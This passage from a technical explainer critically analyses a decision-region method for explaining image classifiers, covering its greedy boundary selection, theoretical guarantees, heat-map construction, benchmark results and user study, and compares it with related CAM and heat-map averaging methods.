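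For the ferry, the single boundary $u = 1$ is enough, since every picture with $u > 1$ is a ship. This region contains all the ships with a clear wheelhouse, whether or not they also have sails. Starting from the yacht gives the region $v > 1$. The method finds the two rules separately, and a ship that satisfies both belongs to both regions.

Now suppose the network requires both features, so that the gap is $\min(u, v) - 1$. The region for any ship needs both boundaries, $u = 1$ and $v = 1$, provided that the reference images include pictures with only a wheelhouse or only sails, and this region contains every ship. Unlike a single saliency map, the regions can distinguish the "either" network from the "both" network, at least when the boundaries are as clean as in this example.

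### Fifty boundaries and a tolerance

Nobody can list all of $\mathcal{P}$ for a real network. The number of boundaries can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, as Bajaj, Chu and colleagues (2021) note in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Graph Neural Networks*, which applies the same construction to networks that classify graphs, such as molecules. Lam and colleagues therefore compute one boundary from each of a random sample of reference images, which gives a small set $\mathcal{Q}$. They tried between 1 and 70 boundaries and settled on 50, because adding more hardly improved the regions' agreement with the network's predictions.

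Computing fifty boundaries takes fifty backward passes, and finding which side of each boundary 5,000 reference images lie on takes 250,000 products of the form $\langle W, t\rangle$. The network is not needed after that, because the remaining steps use only a list, for each boundary, of the images it would remove from the region. The fifty boundaries need not include the input image's own, so the explanation of a photograph may consist entirely of boundaries computed from other photographs.

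Some cats may lie on the dog's side of all fifty sampled boundaries, so no choice among those boundaries can exclude them. Lam and colleagues therefore allow up to $\delta$ wrongly covered images. They set $\delta$ to the number that remain when all the boundaries in $\mathcal{Q}$ are used, which is the smallest value for which the problem has a solution.

A tolerance chosen this way depends on the sample and does not guarantee quality. If a poor sample leaves 300 cats that no boundary can remove, $\delta$ is 300, and the search stops when it reaches that number. Readers will not know this from the final region unless the researcher also reports $\delta$.

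The setting can also be too strict. Suppose a region holds 900 dogs and one cat, and the only boundary that removes the cat also removes 400 dogs. Because the cat can be removed, $\delta$ is zero, and the method loses the 400 dogs. A tolerance of one would have kept all 900 dogs and the cat, and most readers would probably prefer that explanation.

### Removing the cats and keeping the dogs

Each boundary removes some cats but also some dogs. The remaining problem is to choose a set of boundaries that removes every cat that can be removed while losing as few dogs as possible.

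Lam and colleagues prove that this is a "submodular cost submodular cover" problem. A quantity is submodular if it has diminishing returns, meaning that an item adds at least as much to a small collection as to a larger one that includes it. Counts of removed images are submodular. For example, a boundary that would remove four images from the full region removes only two if other boundaries have already removed the other two. "Cover" means that the benefit must reach a required level, here the removal of all but $\delta$ cats, at the lowest cost.

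*Submodular Cost Submodular Cover with an Approximate Oracle* (Crawford, Kuhnle and Thai, 2019), which Lam and colleagues cite on this point, states that the general problem is NP-hard. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. The problem is difficult because different boundaries can remove the same images. If two boundaries remove the same dog, using both loses no more dogs than using one, and if they remove the same cats, the second adds nothing. The value of a boundary therefore depends on which others are in use, and 50 boundaries have about $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ subsets.

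Instead of searching all the subsets, Lam and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It starts with no boundaries and in each round adds the one with the smallest ratio

$$\frac{\text{reference images it would newly remove}}{\text{images of other classes it would newly remove}}.$$

It stops when no more than $\delta$ images of other classes remain, which takes at most as many rounds as there are boundaries.

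Suppose the network has classified six reference images as dogs (d1 to d6) and four as cats (c1 to c4), and the image to explain is d6. There are three boundaries, which together remove every cat, so $\delta$ is zero.

| Boundary | Removes at the start | First ratio | Removes after h2 | Second ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | c1, c2, c3, d1 | 4/3 | c3, d1 | 2 |
| h2 | c1, c2 | 1 | – | – |
| h3 | c3, c4, d2 | 3/2 | c3, c4, d2 | 3/2 |

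The algorithm chooses h2 first, because it removes two cats and no dogs. Of the three cats h1 would remove, only c3 is still in the region, so h1's ratio rises from 4/3 to 2, making it a worse choice. The algorithm adds h3 next and stops with five dogs and no cats. No other choice could have kept more dogs, because only h3 removes c4, and h3 also removes d2.

Cats appear in both halves of the ratio, since the images of other classes are themselves reference images. A boundary that removes any cats therefore has a ratio of

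$$1 + \frac{\text{dogs removed}}{\text{cats removed}},$$

which is never below 1. The added 1 makes no difference to the order of the boundaries, so the rule still prefers those that lose the fewest dogs per cat. But Lam and colleagues also have a rule for ties: if several boundaries have a numerator of zero, take the one with the largest denominator. With their definition this rule never applies, because a boundary with a numerator of zero removes no images at all, and its ratio is 0/0. They presumably had a count of dogs alone in mind.

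Bajaj and colleagues count only the same-class items and add a small constant $\epsilon$ to the numerator. The first ratios in the example become $(1+\epsilon)/3$, $\epsilon/2$ and $(1+\epsilon)/2$, and the algorithm again takes h2 and then h3. If two boundaries remove no dogs, the one that removes more cats now has the smaller ratio, which was the purpose of the tie rule.

When tied boundaries remove no dogs, the missing tie-break does not affect which images end up in the region, because under either formula the algorithm keeps using such boundaries as long as they still remove cats. But it can affect how many boundaries the algorithm uses. For example, one such boundary might remove cat c1 and another might remove both c1 and c2. If the algorithm starts with the boundary that removes both cats, the other becomes unnecessary, but if it starts with the one that removes only c1, it uses both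 boundaries. The choice matters for the explanation because Lam and colleagues average the heat maps of all the boundaries in the final set.

Bajaj and colleagues also changed the search to start from a class rather than a particular input. They look for the region that contains the most members of the class, set those members aside, and search again among the rest until none are left. For a network that recognises some ships by the wheelhouse, some by the sails and some by the bow, the ideal result would be three regions. Such a set is closer to an explanation of the class than a region built around one photograph, although the last few regions may contain only one or two members each.

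### How good the greedy choice is

A greedy algorithm can miss the best set of boundaries. Suppose boundary g1 removes three of the four cats and one dog, while g2 removes all four cats and two other dogs. The ratios are 4/3 and 3/2, so the algorithm picks g1. It must then add g2 to remove the last cat, and it loses three dogs when g2 alone would have lost two. A final check could fix this by deleting any boundary that isn't needed to keep the cats out, but the algorithm printed in Lam and colleagues' paper doesn't include one.

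The algorithm can lose even more dogs when several boundaries remove the same ones. Suppose there are 25 cats and two groups of 25 boundaries, and each group has one boundary that removes each cat. Every boundary in the first group removes the same ten dogs, while each boundary in the second removes nine dogs that no other boundary removes. Since nine is less than ten, the algorithm always chooses from the second group and loses 225 dogs. The first group would have removed all the cats and lost only ten dogs. A deletion step doesn't help, because every chosen boundary is needed.

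Lam and colleagues cite a 1982 paper by Wolsey for their greedy algorithm. Wolsey proved that the greedy solution's cost is at most $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \dots + \frac{1}{d}$ times the lowest possible cost, where $d$ is the largest benefit of any single item. *Submodular Optimization with Submodular Cover and Submodular Knapsack Constraints* (Iyer and Bilmes, 2013) explains that this result applies when the total cost is the sum of the items' individual costs. The number of removed images is not such a sum, because two boundaries can remove the same image.

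Crawford and colleagues report a guarantee for overlapping costs, proved by Wan and others in 2010. It multiplies a similar logarithmic factor by the "curvature" of the cost, which is the largest ratio of the sum of some items' separate costs to their joint cost. If ten boundaries all remove the same 500 images, the curvature is at least 10. But the guarantee covers an algorithm that divides each item's new benefit by its full original cost. Lam and colleagues count only the images that a boundary would newly remove, so their algorithm can choose differently and the guarantee does not apply to it.

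Even if Wolsey's theorem did apply, it would provide almost no information. Suppose the pool holds 2,500 dogs and 2,500 cats, and all the cats can be removed. Every acceptable region then removes all 2,500 cats and anywhere from none to all of the dogs, so it removes between 2,500 and 5,000 images in total. The worst acceptable region is therefore within a factor of two of the best, even without the theorem. Wolsey's factor exceeds two once a single boundary removes four cats, and useful boundaries remove hundreds.

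A meaningful guarantee would have to count only the dogs. The task is then Red-Blue Set Cover, the problem of choosing sets from a collection so that together they include every blue element and as few red ones as possible. Here the cats are blue, the dogs are red, and each boundary corresponds to the set of images it removes. In *Approximating Red-Blue Set Cover and Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment*, Chlamtáč, Makarychev and Vakilian (2023) give an algorithm whose loss is at most about the cube root of the number of sets times the best possible loss, apart from logarithmic factors. They also show that, if a conjecture about hypergraphs is true, no fast algorithm can do better than about the fourth root.

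These guarantees are weak for 50 boundaries. Chlamtáč and colleagues quote an older guarantee by Elkin and Peleg, a factor of $2\sqrt{m \log(n + k)}$ for $m$ sets, $n$ red elements and $k$ blue ones. With 50 boundaries and 5,000 images, the factor is about 50, so if the best region loses 10 dogs, the guarantee allows a loss of about 500. The cube-root bound grows more slowly, but its logarithmic factors probably make it weaker at this size. Both bounds apply to more elaborate algorithms than the greedy one.

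The algorithm that Lam and colleagues use therefore has no useful guarantee of finding the largest region. It may still perform well, since Iyer and Bilmes found that their own algorithms for this class of problems typically did much better than the worst-case bounds suggest. Because the problem has only 50 yes-or-no choices, a modern integer-programming solver might well find the exact answer, which would show how many more images the largest region contains than the greedy one. A region that is smaller than necessary understates how widely an explanation applies, but it doesn't make the explanation false for the images inside it.

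### Whether the computed boundaries are real

The larger difficulty is that Lam and colleagues' claim about the boundaries follows from OpenBox only for some images. They write that the hyperplane computed from any image "is exactly a linear boundary" of the network, and that this follows easily.

A network with a single feature $t$ is enough to show this. Let the dog score minus the cat score be

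$$m(t) = 0.5t + 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 2).$$

The difference is positive for $t > 0$ and negative for $t < 0$, so the network's decision boundary is $t = 0$. An image at $t = 3$ has a score gap of $1.5 + 0.5 = 2$. The ReLU unit is on there and the slope is 1, so $W = 1$ and $b = 2 - 3 = -1$, which puts the computed boundary at $t = 1$. But at $t = 1$ the "dog" score is still higher by 0.5, so the network's prediction does not change there.

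| Image at | Slope of the gap | Computed boundary | True boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t = -1$ | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $t = 1$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $t = 3$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The formula extends the image's local slope in a straight line until the gap reaches zero. The result is correct if no ReLU unit switches before then. Starting from $t = 3$, the unit switches at $t = 2$, and the local formula no longer describes the network beyond that point.

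Chu and colleagues had already shown, in a plot of a small network's linear classifiers, that a polytope supplies a piece of the decision boundary only if the boundary crosses it. A polytope that the boundary does not cross contains a single class, and its linear classifier reflects what members of that class have in common. That classifier still has a hyperplane on which its two scores are equal, but the hyperplane lies outside the polytope, where the classifier does not apply.

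The error can also go the other way. If the score difference is $t - 0.5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(t - 2)$, the true boundary is again $t = 0$, but an image at $t = 3$ has a score difference of 2.5 and a slope of 0.5, which puts the computed boundary at $t = -2$. The region $t > -2$ wrongly includes every cat between −2 and 0. Lam and colleagues attribute wrongly covered images to boundaries missing from the sample, but misplaced boundaries within the sample can have the same effect.

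How often this happens in a real classifier is an empirical question. An image that the network classifies confidently probably lies far from the decision boundary, with many of VGG-19's 8,192 hidden units switching on the way, so exact pieces may well be the exception. A researcher could check each boundary by moving from the image to the nearest point on its hyperplane,

$$t^* = \psi(x) - \frac{\Delta G(\psi(x))}{\|W\|^2}\, W,$$

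and running the fully connected layers there. If the same units are on and the same two classes have the highest scores, the hyperplane really is part of the decision boundary at that point. If not, it may still cross the image's polytope somewhere else, and finding out takes a further search.

One could also sample real pieces of the boundary from the start, by repeatedly halving the straight line between the feature maps of a dog and a cat until the search closes in on a point where the prediction changes. Just beside that point, the gradient of the difference between the two leading scores gives a real piece of the boundary. In the example, a search between $t = 3$ and $t = -1$ ends at $t = 0$, as it should. The points along the line may not correspond to any photograph, but they are valid inputs to the function that the fully connected layers compute.

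The edge of a region is not always a place where the network's answer changes. A genuine piece of the decision boundary covers only part of the space, but the method extends it across the whole space, including places where it separates nothing. In the "either" network, the line $u = 1$ is a real boundary for pictures with few sails, but where $v > 1$ there are ships on both sides of it. Extending the line is useful in the ship example because it lets the method separate the wheelhouse rule from the sail rule.

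With more than two classes, a boundary may not involve the class being explained. A cat image whose second-highest score is for "rabbit" gives the hyperplane where the cat and rabbit scores are equal. The greedy algorithm can use this hyperplane as a side of a dog region if it removes enough cats and few dogs. The explanation of a dog would then include a boundary between cats and rabbits.

All this weakens the claim that the images in a region share the network's own decision logic. In OpenBox, the network applies exactly the same linear formula to all images in a polytope. Lam and colleagues' regions don't guarantee this. With the boundary at $t = 1$, the dogs at $t = 1.5$ and $t = 3$ are in the same region, although the network applies different formulas to them. It applies the same formula, $0.5t$, to the dogs at $t = 0.5$ and $t = 1.5$, but only the second is in the region.

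The region is better described as a rule that approximates the network's behaviour on the reference images. Its candidate sides come from the network, since each $W$ is the true gradient of a score gap at some image, and in that respect the rule is less arbitrary than one fitted to the predictions alone. But the method selects sides only by which reference images they remove. This does not guarantee that the network treats a new image in the region the same way, so that would need to be tested on new images.

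The layers after the last feature map also limit how much variety the method can find within a class. In a network with global average pooling and a single linear layer, no ReLU units follow the last feature map. With two classes, every image then yields the same hyperplane, which is the true decision boundary, and the whole class lies on one side of it. With more classes, each class still fills one convex region. The method could therefore place all the ships in a single decision region even if the convolutional layers detect wheelhouses and sails through separate channels.

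## Turning the shared region into heat maps, and how well they carried over to new images

A decision region is a list of hyperplanes in feature space, which people cannot read directly. Each hyperplane has 100,352 coefficients, because the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 has 512 channels of 14 by 14 cells. Lam and colleagues therefore draw each boundary of a region as a heat map on the photograph and show the average of those maps.

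### From coefficients to a heat map

The procedure is Grad-CAM's, with the coefficients $W$ of a boundary in place of the gradient of a class score. If the photograph lies on the negative side of the boundary, the method first reverses the signs of $W$ and $b$, so that positive values always count towards being inside the region. It then averages the coefficients over the $Z$ cells of each channel,

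$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j W_{ij}^k,$$

and computes a raw map $\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\sum_k \alpha_k \psi^k(x)\big)$, where $\psi^k(x)$ is channel $k$ of the feature map. Each boundary's map is normalised before it enters the average.

Suppose channel 1 responds to snouts and channel 2 to floppy ears, and a dog region has two boundaries. The first has channel weights of 0.5 and 0, the second 0.5 and 1. One photograph has the snout in the top left cell and an ear in the top right:

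$$\psi^1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \psi^2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Dividing each raw map by its largest value and averaging the two gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In a second photograph from the same region, the snout is at the bottom right and the ear at the bottom left, both with an activation of 3. The same weights give

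$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix},\ \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The heat map highlights the snout and the ear in their new positions because the weights apply to channels rather than to locations in the image.

All the images in a region lie on the same side of the same hyperplanes, so they share the same coefficients, signs and channel weights. A new photograph in the region therefore needs only a forward pass to get its map. Reusing ordinary Grad-CAM weights isn't justified in this way, because they come from the gradient at one image and may differ at the next. However, the shared weights explain why a photograph is inside the region, which accounts for the network's choice of class only to the extent that the region matches the network's own classifications.

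Normalising each map before averaging gives every boundary equal weight, whether it excluded one leftover cat or a thousand. If a dog region includes a boundary between cats and rabbits, part of the heat on every dog marks what puts it on the cat side or the rabbit side of that boundary.

Averaging the coefficients within a channel also loses information about position. Take a channel with

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad \text{and activations} \quad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

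Only the top left cell affects which side of the boundary the image is on. But the averaged weight is 1, so the map equals the activations and is hottest at the bottom right, where the boundary has no weight. In *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, Draelos and Carin (2020) traced the same fault in Grad-CAM to its averaging step. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, and found that most methods of this family still gave that part positive scores.

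The method could have avoided this by multiplying each coefficient of $W$ by the activation in its own cell, as HiResCAM does with gradients, because images in a region share the whole of $W$, not just its averages. Before ReLU, the cells of such a map would add up to $\langle W, \psi(x)\rangle$, which together with $b$ determines which side of the boundary the image falls on.

### Ranking the images in a region

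Lam and colleagues show the heat maps alongside similar reference images from the same region. They measure similarity by projecting both feature maps onto the normal of each boundary and adding up the differences:

$$\mathrm{Dist}(x, x') = \sum_{h \in P(x)} \big| \langle W_h, \psi(x)\rangle - \langle W_h, \psi(x')\rangle \big|.$$

In the ship example, the region around a ferry at $u = 2$, $v = 0$ has the single boundary $u = 1$, with $W = (1, 0)$. A ship with the same wheelhouse evidence and large sails, at $(2, 3)$, is at distance 0 from the ferry. A second ferry at $(2.5, 0)$ is at distance 0.5. The ordinary Euclidean distances would be 3 and 0.5, which reverses the order. The sails don't affect the ranking because this region doesn't depend on them.

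The formula has a small technical risk. Doubling $W$ and $b$ leaves a hyperplane in place but doubles the distances measured along its normal, so the boundaries with the steepest gradients dominate the ranking unless the normals all have the same length.

In one published example, the input was a face that the network classified as female. The four nearest images by this distance were all adult women, and the shared heat maps marked the eyes and eyebrows in each. By Euclidean distance, the fourth nearest image was a baby. Lam and colleagues count this against Euclidean distance, but the network had also classified the baby as female, possibly from the same cues. Another example started from a "non-food" picture of people outdoors. The nearest images by the shared region's distance all contained people, and the shared heat maps marked their bodies. The nearest images by Euclidean distance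 were landscapes, and Grad-CAM weights taken from the first picture highlighted the scenery in them. Both examples show what the output looks like, but a reader can judge from them only whether it is plausible.

### Average Drop and Average Increase

For a numerical test, Lam and colleagues keep the 20% of pixels that an explanation ranks highest, black out the rest and run the network again. Write $Y_c(e)$ for the score of class $c$ on an image $e$, and $e'$ for the masked copy. The scores are presumably softmax probabilities, since the printed ones never exceed 1. Over a set $S$ of images,

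$$\text{Average Drop} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{e \in S} \frac{\max(0,\ Y_c(e) - Y_c(e'))}{Y_c(e)},$$

and Average Increase is the share of images for which $Y_c(e') > Y_c(e)$. A good explanation has a low drop and a high increase.

Suppose masking lowers one image's score from 0.90 to 0.72 and raises another's from 0.50 to 0.60. The first image loses 0.18/0.90 = 20% of its score and the second counts as a drop of zero, so the Average Drop is 10%. One of the two scores rose, so the Average Increase is 50%. It would still be 50% if the second score had risen only to 0.51. An image whose score starts at 1.00 can never count as an increase.

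An uninformative heat map can easily score well on both measures in their more common form, which multiplies the image by the heat map instead of keeping a fixed share of pixels. *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (2021) showed this with a "Fake-CAM" map that is 1 everywhere except in one corner pixel, where it is 0. The masked image is almost identical to the original, so the scores are almost ideal. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues, 2026) compared several measures with reference scores on two synthetic datasets, one of which has geometric shapes on busy backgrounds where only the shape can identify the class. Of these measures, Average Drop correlated most weakly with the reference scores.

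Keeping exactly 20% of the pixels blocks the Fake-CAM trick, since a map of ones has no meaningful top fifth, so the poor correlation may not fully carry over. The fixed share also has a drawback, because a fifth of the image is a lot for a distant cat but little for a face that fills the frame. A photograph that is four fifths black is also unlike anything in the training data, which is a problem with masking tests in general.

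### Results on four small problems

Lam and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-19 for each of four datasets: cats and dogs, male and female faces, retinal scans (normal or one of three diseases), and food or not food. They used 2,500 reference images per class, except for food, where they used all 3,000 training images. They grouped each class's reference images into ten clusters by their feature maps and built one region around the image nearest each cluster's centre. This gave 40 explanations for the retinal scans and 20 for each of the other datasets.

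They then took 1,000 unseen images per dataset and explained each with a region that contained it. If no region contained an image, they used the region from the nearest cluster centre.

The comparison methods were Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and ACE. Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the gradients differently, Score-CAM weights channels by the class score of masked copies of the image, and ACE describes a class by clusters of similar image segments. None of these methods includes a rule for applying an explanation to other images, so Lam and colleagues added one. For the three CAM methods, they computed channel weights at the image nearest each cluster centre and applied them to the unseen images closest to that centre. For ACE, they cut the new image into segments and matched these to the concepts already found. The table gives means over five runs, as Average Drop /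 Average Increase in percent.

| Dataset | Decision regions | Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM++ | Score-CAM | ACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 2.00 / 30.72 | 2.30 / 32.90 | 3.07 / 29.12 | 3.72 / 28.10 | 36.27 / 1.36 |
| Faces | 12.70 / 6.12 | 23.01 / 4.40 | 29.53 / 3.46 | 23.88 / 3.30 | 46.37 / 2.26 |
| Retinal scans | 12.57 / 27.54 | 35.34 / 22.02 | 21.04 / 23.24 | 14.12 / 25.60 | 65.36 / 4.44 |
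| Food | 8.08 / 26.66 | 9.22 / 23.34 | 9.04 / 22.14 | 10.44 / 19.56 | 39.88 / 24.80 |

The decision regions have the lowest drop on every dataset and the highest increase on all but cats and dogs, where Grad-CAM's is about two points higher. On the faces, their drop is little more than half that of the next best method. On the retinal scans, they are far ahead of Grad-CAM but only 1.55 points ahead of Score-CAM, whose results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.39. On cats and dogs, every method except ACE lost less than 4% of the score, so the differences between them are small. On the food pictures, ACE had the second-highest increase but by far the worst drop, which shows why one measure isn't enough.

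### What else could produce the lead

The comparison is less even than it looks, because someone who wants a Grad-CAM map of a new photograph would run Grad-CAM on it, which takes one backward pass. The table measures how well borrowed weights work. That is a fair test of representativeness, but it doesn't reflect the choice a user faces.

A second experiment on the reference images comes closer to that choice. Lam and colleagues explained 1,000 of them with each method and applied each explanation to the $K$ most similar images. With $K = 1$, where the only image is the one the explanation came from, Score-CAM had a slightly lower drop than the decision regions on three of the four datasets. For larger $K$, the regions had the lower drop. So on the original image, a shared explanation worked almost as well as a good individual one, but not better.

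Some of the remaining advantage may have nothing to do with regions. With two classes, the probability of "female" depends only on the gap between the two class scores:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_{\text{female}} - S_{\text{male}})}}.$$

A channel that raises both scores equally leaves $P$ unchanged, and its weight in the region's map is zero because $W$ is the gradient of the gap between the scores. Grad-CAM differentiates the "female" score alone and gives that channel a positive weight, so some of the 20% of pixels it selects show evidence that can't affect the test. Running Grad-CAM on the gap would have removed this difference.

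The region's map also averages over several boundaries, each computed at a different reference image, while the CAM methods take their weights from a single image. Averaging the Grad-CAM weights of all the images in a cluster would be a natural method to compare against, and much simpler than solving a covering problem.

Finally, in the experiment with $K$ similar images, the methods explained different sets of images, because the region method selected them with its own ranking and the others used Euclidean distance. Lam and colleagues attribute a poor Average Increase on the food data to the many images in their ranking that already had scores close to 100%. Such images may also keep their scores better under masking, which would lower the Average Drop regardless of what the heat map marks. All methods were tested on the same 1,000 unseen images, but only the region method could choose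 an explanation by checking which region an image was in. Giving Grad-CAM the same region assignments would show how much of the lead comes from the maps and how much from the matching.

### The retina study

Lam and colleagues also tested whether the explanations help people. They recruited 20 people with no knowledge of retinal disease, gave them a ten-minute written tutorial, and asked them to classify 50 scans as healthy or showing DME, a retinal disease. A correct answer earned 2 points if marked "definite" and 1 if marked "maybe", a wrong answer lost the same number, and "not sure" scored 0. Everyone could see the network's prediction. The network was 97% accurate on this task, but the researchers told participants it was 80% accurate, to simulate people's distrust of such systems.

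Each participant then answered the same 50 questions again in a new order, and this time could view heat maps and similar scans. Improvement was greater among participants who used these explanations more often.

All 20 participants took the test without explanations first, and no control group took it twice without them, so practice may account for some or all of the improvement. Practice doesn't directly explain the link between improvement and frequency of use, but motivation could, since people who try harder probably click more and also answer more carefully. Twenty people is also a small sample for a trend, and when the plot groups them by number of clicks, the 60–90 bin is empty.

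Scores could also rise because people trusted the network more. Under the scoring rule, a person who copied the network's answer every time would expect $50 \times (0.97 - 0.03) = 47$ points by marking each answer "maybe" and 94 by marking each one "definite". If the heat maps only led people to trust a network whose accuracy the researchers had understated, scores would rise steeply even if nobody learned to read a scan and the maps were not faithful. The researchers could have tested this with a second group shown heat maps from a network with random weights.

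### Agreement with the network, and coverage

The regions also work as a classifier, since each one assigns its class to every image inside it. If several regions contain an image, the one with the most reference images decides. Lam and colleagues compared these answers with the network's own and counted the images in at least one region. On unseen images the results, in percent, were:

| Dataset | Agreement with the network | Coverage |
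|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 99.28 | 99.84 |
| Faces | 98.98 | 98.18 |
| Retinal scans | 98.44 | 99.88 |
| Food | 98.54 | 99.68 |

The choice of 50 boundaries is based on curves of this agreement and of accuracy on the true labels, but these curves don't show how the number of boundaries affects the heat maps.

Agreement was slightly higher on the reference images, but high agreement there is almost guaranteed, because the search chooses boundaries to keep out reference images of other classes. The unseen images are the real test, and 98% to 99% agreement on them is a good result. This partly resolves the doubt about misplaced boundaries, because badly misplaced ones should have produced more errors.

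But the task is easy. A network that is right about 94% to 99% of the time has probably separated the two classes widely by its last convolutional layer, and many rough rules would then reproduce its answers. Lam and colleagues report no comparison with an obvious rule that was already available, which is to give each new photograph the class of its nearest cluster centre. If that rule also agreed with the network on 98% of images, the high agreement would reflect the separation of the classes more than the quality of the regions.

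The results for the retinal scans suggest that the regions sometimes classify images differently from the network. The network correctly diagnosed 97.50% of the 1,000 unseen scans, and the regions 98.14% of those they covered. Lam and colleagues attribute results like this to coverage, since the network may tend to misclassify the images outside all regions. That could be true of the faces, where about 18 images were outside, but only about one retinal scan was. The regions classified about 980 scans correctly and the network 975, so the regions must have been right on some scans that the network got wrong. This would be welcome in a second classifier, but on those scans the region does not describe what the network did.

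Coverage also doesn't measure how many distinct rules the regions represent. Twenty regions that cover 99.84% of the cats and dogs might represent twenty distinct rules, or one very large region per class and eighteen redundant ones.

### Wide regions and later methods

An independent test suggests that the regions are very wide. Chang, Kwon and Choi (2024), in *Understanding Distributed Representations of Concepts in Deep Neural Networks without Supervision*, ran the method on three networks trained only to tell cats from dogs: a VGG-19, a ResNet50 and a MobileNetV2. For each of 50 randomly chosen pets, they collected a group of images from its region and measured the share that showed the same breed as that pet. The shares averaged 0.045, 0.056 and 0.056. Groups of nearest neighbours by Euclidean distance scored between 0.166 and 0.275.

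The photographs came from the Oxford pet collection, which has 25 dog breeds and 12 cat breeds, with roughly equal numbers of images per breed. Picking images of the right species at random would match the breed about 2/37 of the time, or 0.054. The regions therefore distinguished dogs from cats but not breeds within each species. This is expected for ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, because a single linear layer follows their pooled features, so each class fills one convex region. VGG-19 has several fully connected layers but did no better.

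A region that mixes breeds can still be faithful to the network. If the network recognises every dog by its snout, one region should hold all the dogs, and a method that split them by breed would add distinctions the network doesn't make. Chang and colleagues also gave every method groups of the same size. If they drew the images from anywhere in the region rather than from the top of its similarity ranking, the low figure isn't evidence about the ranking. Still, a search that rewards a region only for its size does nothing to separate two strategies when one region can hold both.

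Their own method builds a region from the neurons' on and off states. It starts with the 5 to 10 images whose on/off patterns are closest to the chosen image's. Among the neurons that have the same state in all of these images, it selects the 9 to 15 whose state is rarest in the rest of the data. For example, a neuron that is on in all 8 similar images is a good choice if it is on in 10% of the others, but a poor one if it is on in 95%. The region contains every image in which the selected neurons have those states. Breed purity rose to between 0.346 and 0.408.

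Neurons actually switch at these boundaries, so the method avoids the problem of extending a local formula too far. But it picks neurons for being distinctive, without checking whether they affect the class score. It also ignores the predicted class. One region held pictures labelled "oboe", "stage" and "cocktail shaker", apparently because each showed a person with a stick. This shared feature describes something the images have in common inside the network, but does not fully explain why they were classified as they were.

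Chang and colleagues applied this newer method to Mini-ImageNet, which has 100 classes, but tested the older one only on cats and dogs. The adaptation to graph networks by Bajaj and colleagues shares an author with the original, so it is not an independent check. The four classes of retinal scans therefore remain the hardest published test of the original method on images. With 1,000 classes there are 499,500 pairs, and 50 sampled boundaries can represent at most 50 of them. Many images of other classes would probably stay inside every possible region, and the tolerance $\delta$ would rise to accommodate them, though a larger sample of boundaries might help.

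More recently, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also moved away from decision boundaries in *DiffCAM*. They object that CAM methods often judge the importance of features by gradients at the boundary, and instead base their maps on how an image's features differ from those of a set of reference data.

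## Averaging and clustering heat maps

Lam and colleagues begin with boundaries in feature space and draw heat maps only at the end. Other methods first compute an ordinary heat map for every image of a class and then summarise the maps.

### What an average loses

The simplest summary is the pixel-by-pixel mean of all the maps. For example, a network might recognise 80% of its horse pictures by the animal, which is always in the centre, and the other 20% by a copyright tag that appears equally often in each of the four corners. If every map gives its cue a relevance of 1, the average is 0.8 in the centre and 0.05 in each corner. On an ordinary colour scale the corners look empty, and a reader would conclude that the network has a single strategy. If the tag were always in the same corner, that corner would average 0.2 and would probably be visible.

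Averaging has revealed a real shortcut because the shortcut appeared in roughly the same place in many pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 classes. One was a CNN pretrained on ImageNet. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises local edge patterns in eight overlapping areas of the picture and adds up the weighted evidence. A fifth of the horse pictures have a source tag as a watermark at the bottom or bottom left, and the Fisher vector classifier's average map for "horse" was hottest there. Its average map for "boat" was hottest along the bottom, where the water is. The CNN's average maps showed a patch around the centre, which is no more informative than the average map for ships.

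An average of signed relevance has a second weakness. A cue that counts for the class in half of the pictures and equally strongly against it in the other half averages zero. The global map from *AGOP as Explanation* avoids this, because it averages squared derivatives. AGOP stands for "averaged gradient outer product", a matrix whose entry for input positions $i$ and $j$ is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x} \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j},$$

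where the sum runs over $n$ images. The map shows only the diagonal, where $i = j$. If the derivative is 1 wherever the tag matters and 0 elsewhere, each corner again gets 0.05.

The off-diagonal entries of the matrix contain more information. A second network that responds to all four corners at once in 5% of the pictures has the same diagonal as the network above, with 0.05 in each corner. But the entries for pairs of corners are 0.05 for the second network and 0 for the first, because none of the first network's pictures depends on two corners. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, however, the full matrix has about 22.7 billion entries, and it still doesn't show which pictures depend on a tag. Clustering can identify those pictures because it sorts them into groups before anything is averaged.

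### Spectral Relevance Analysis

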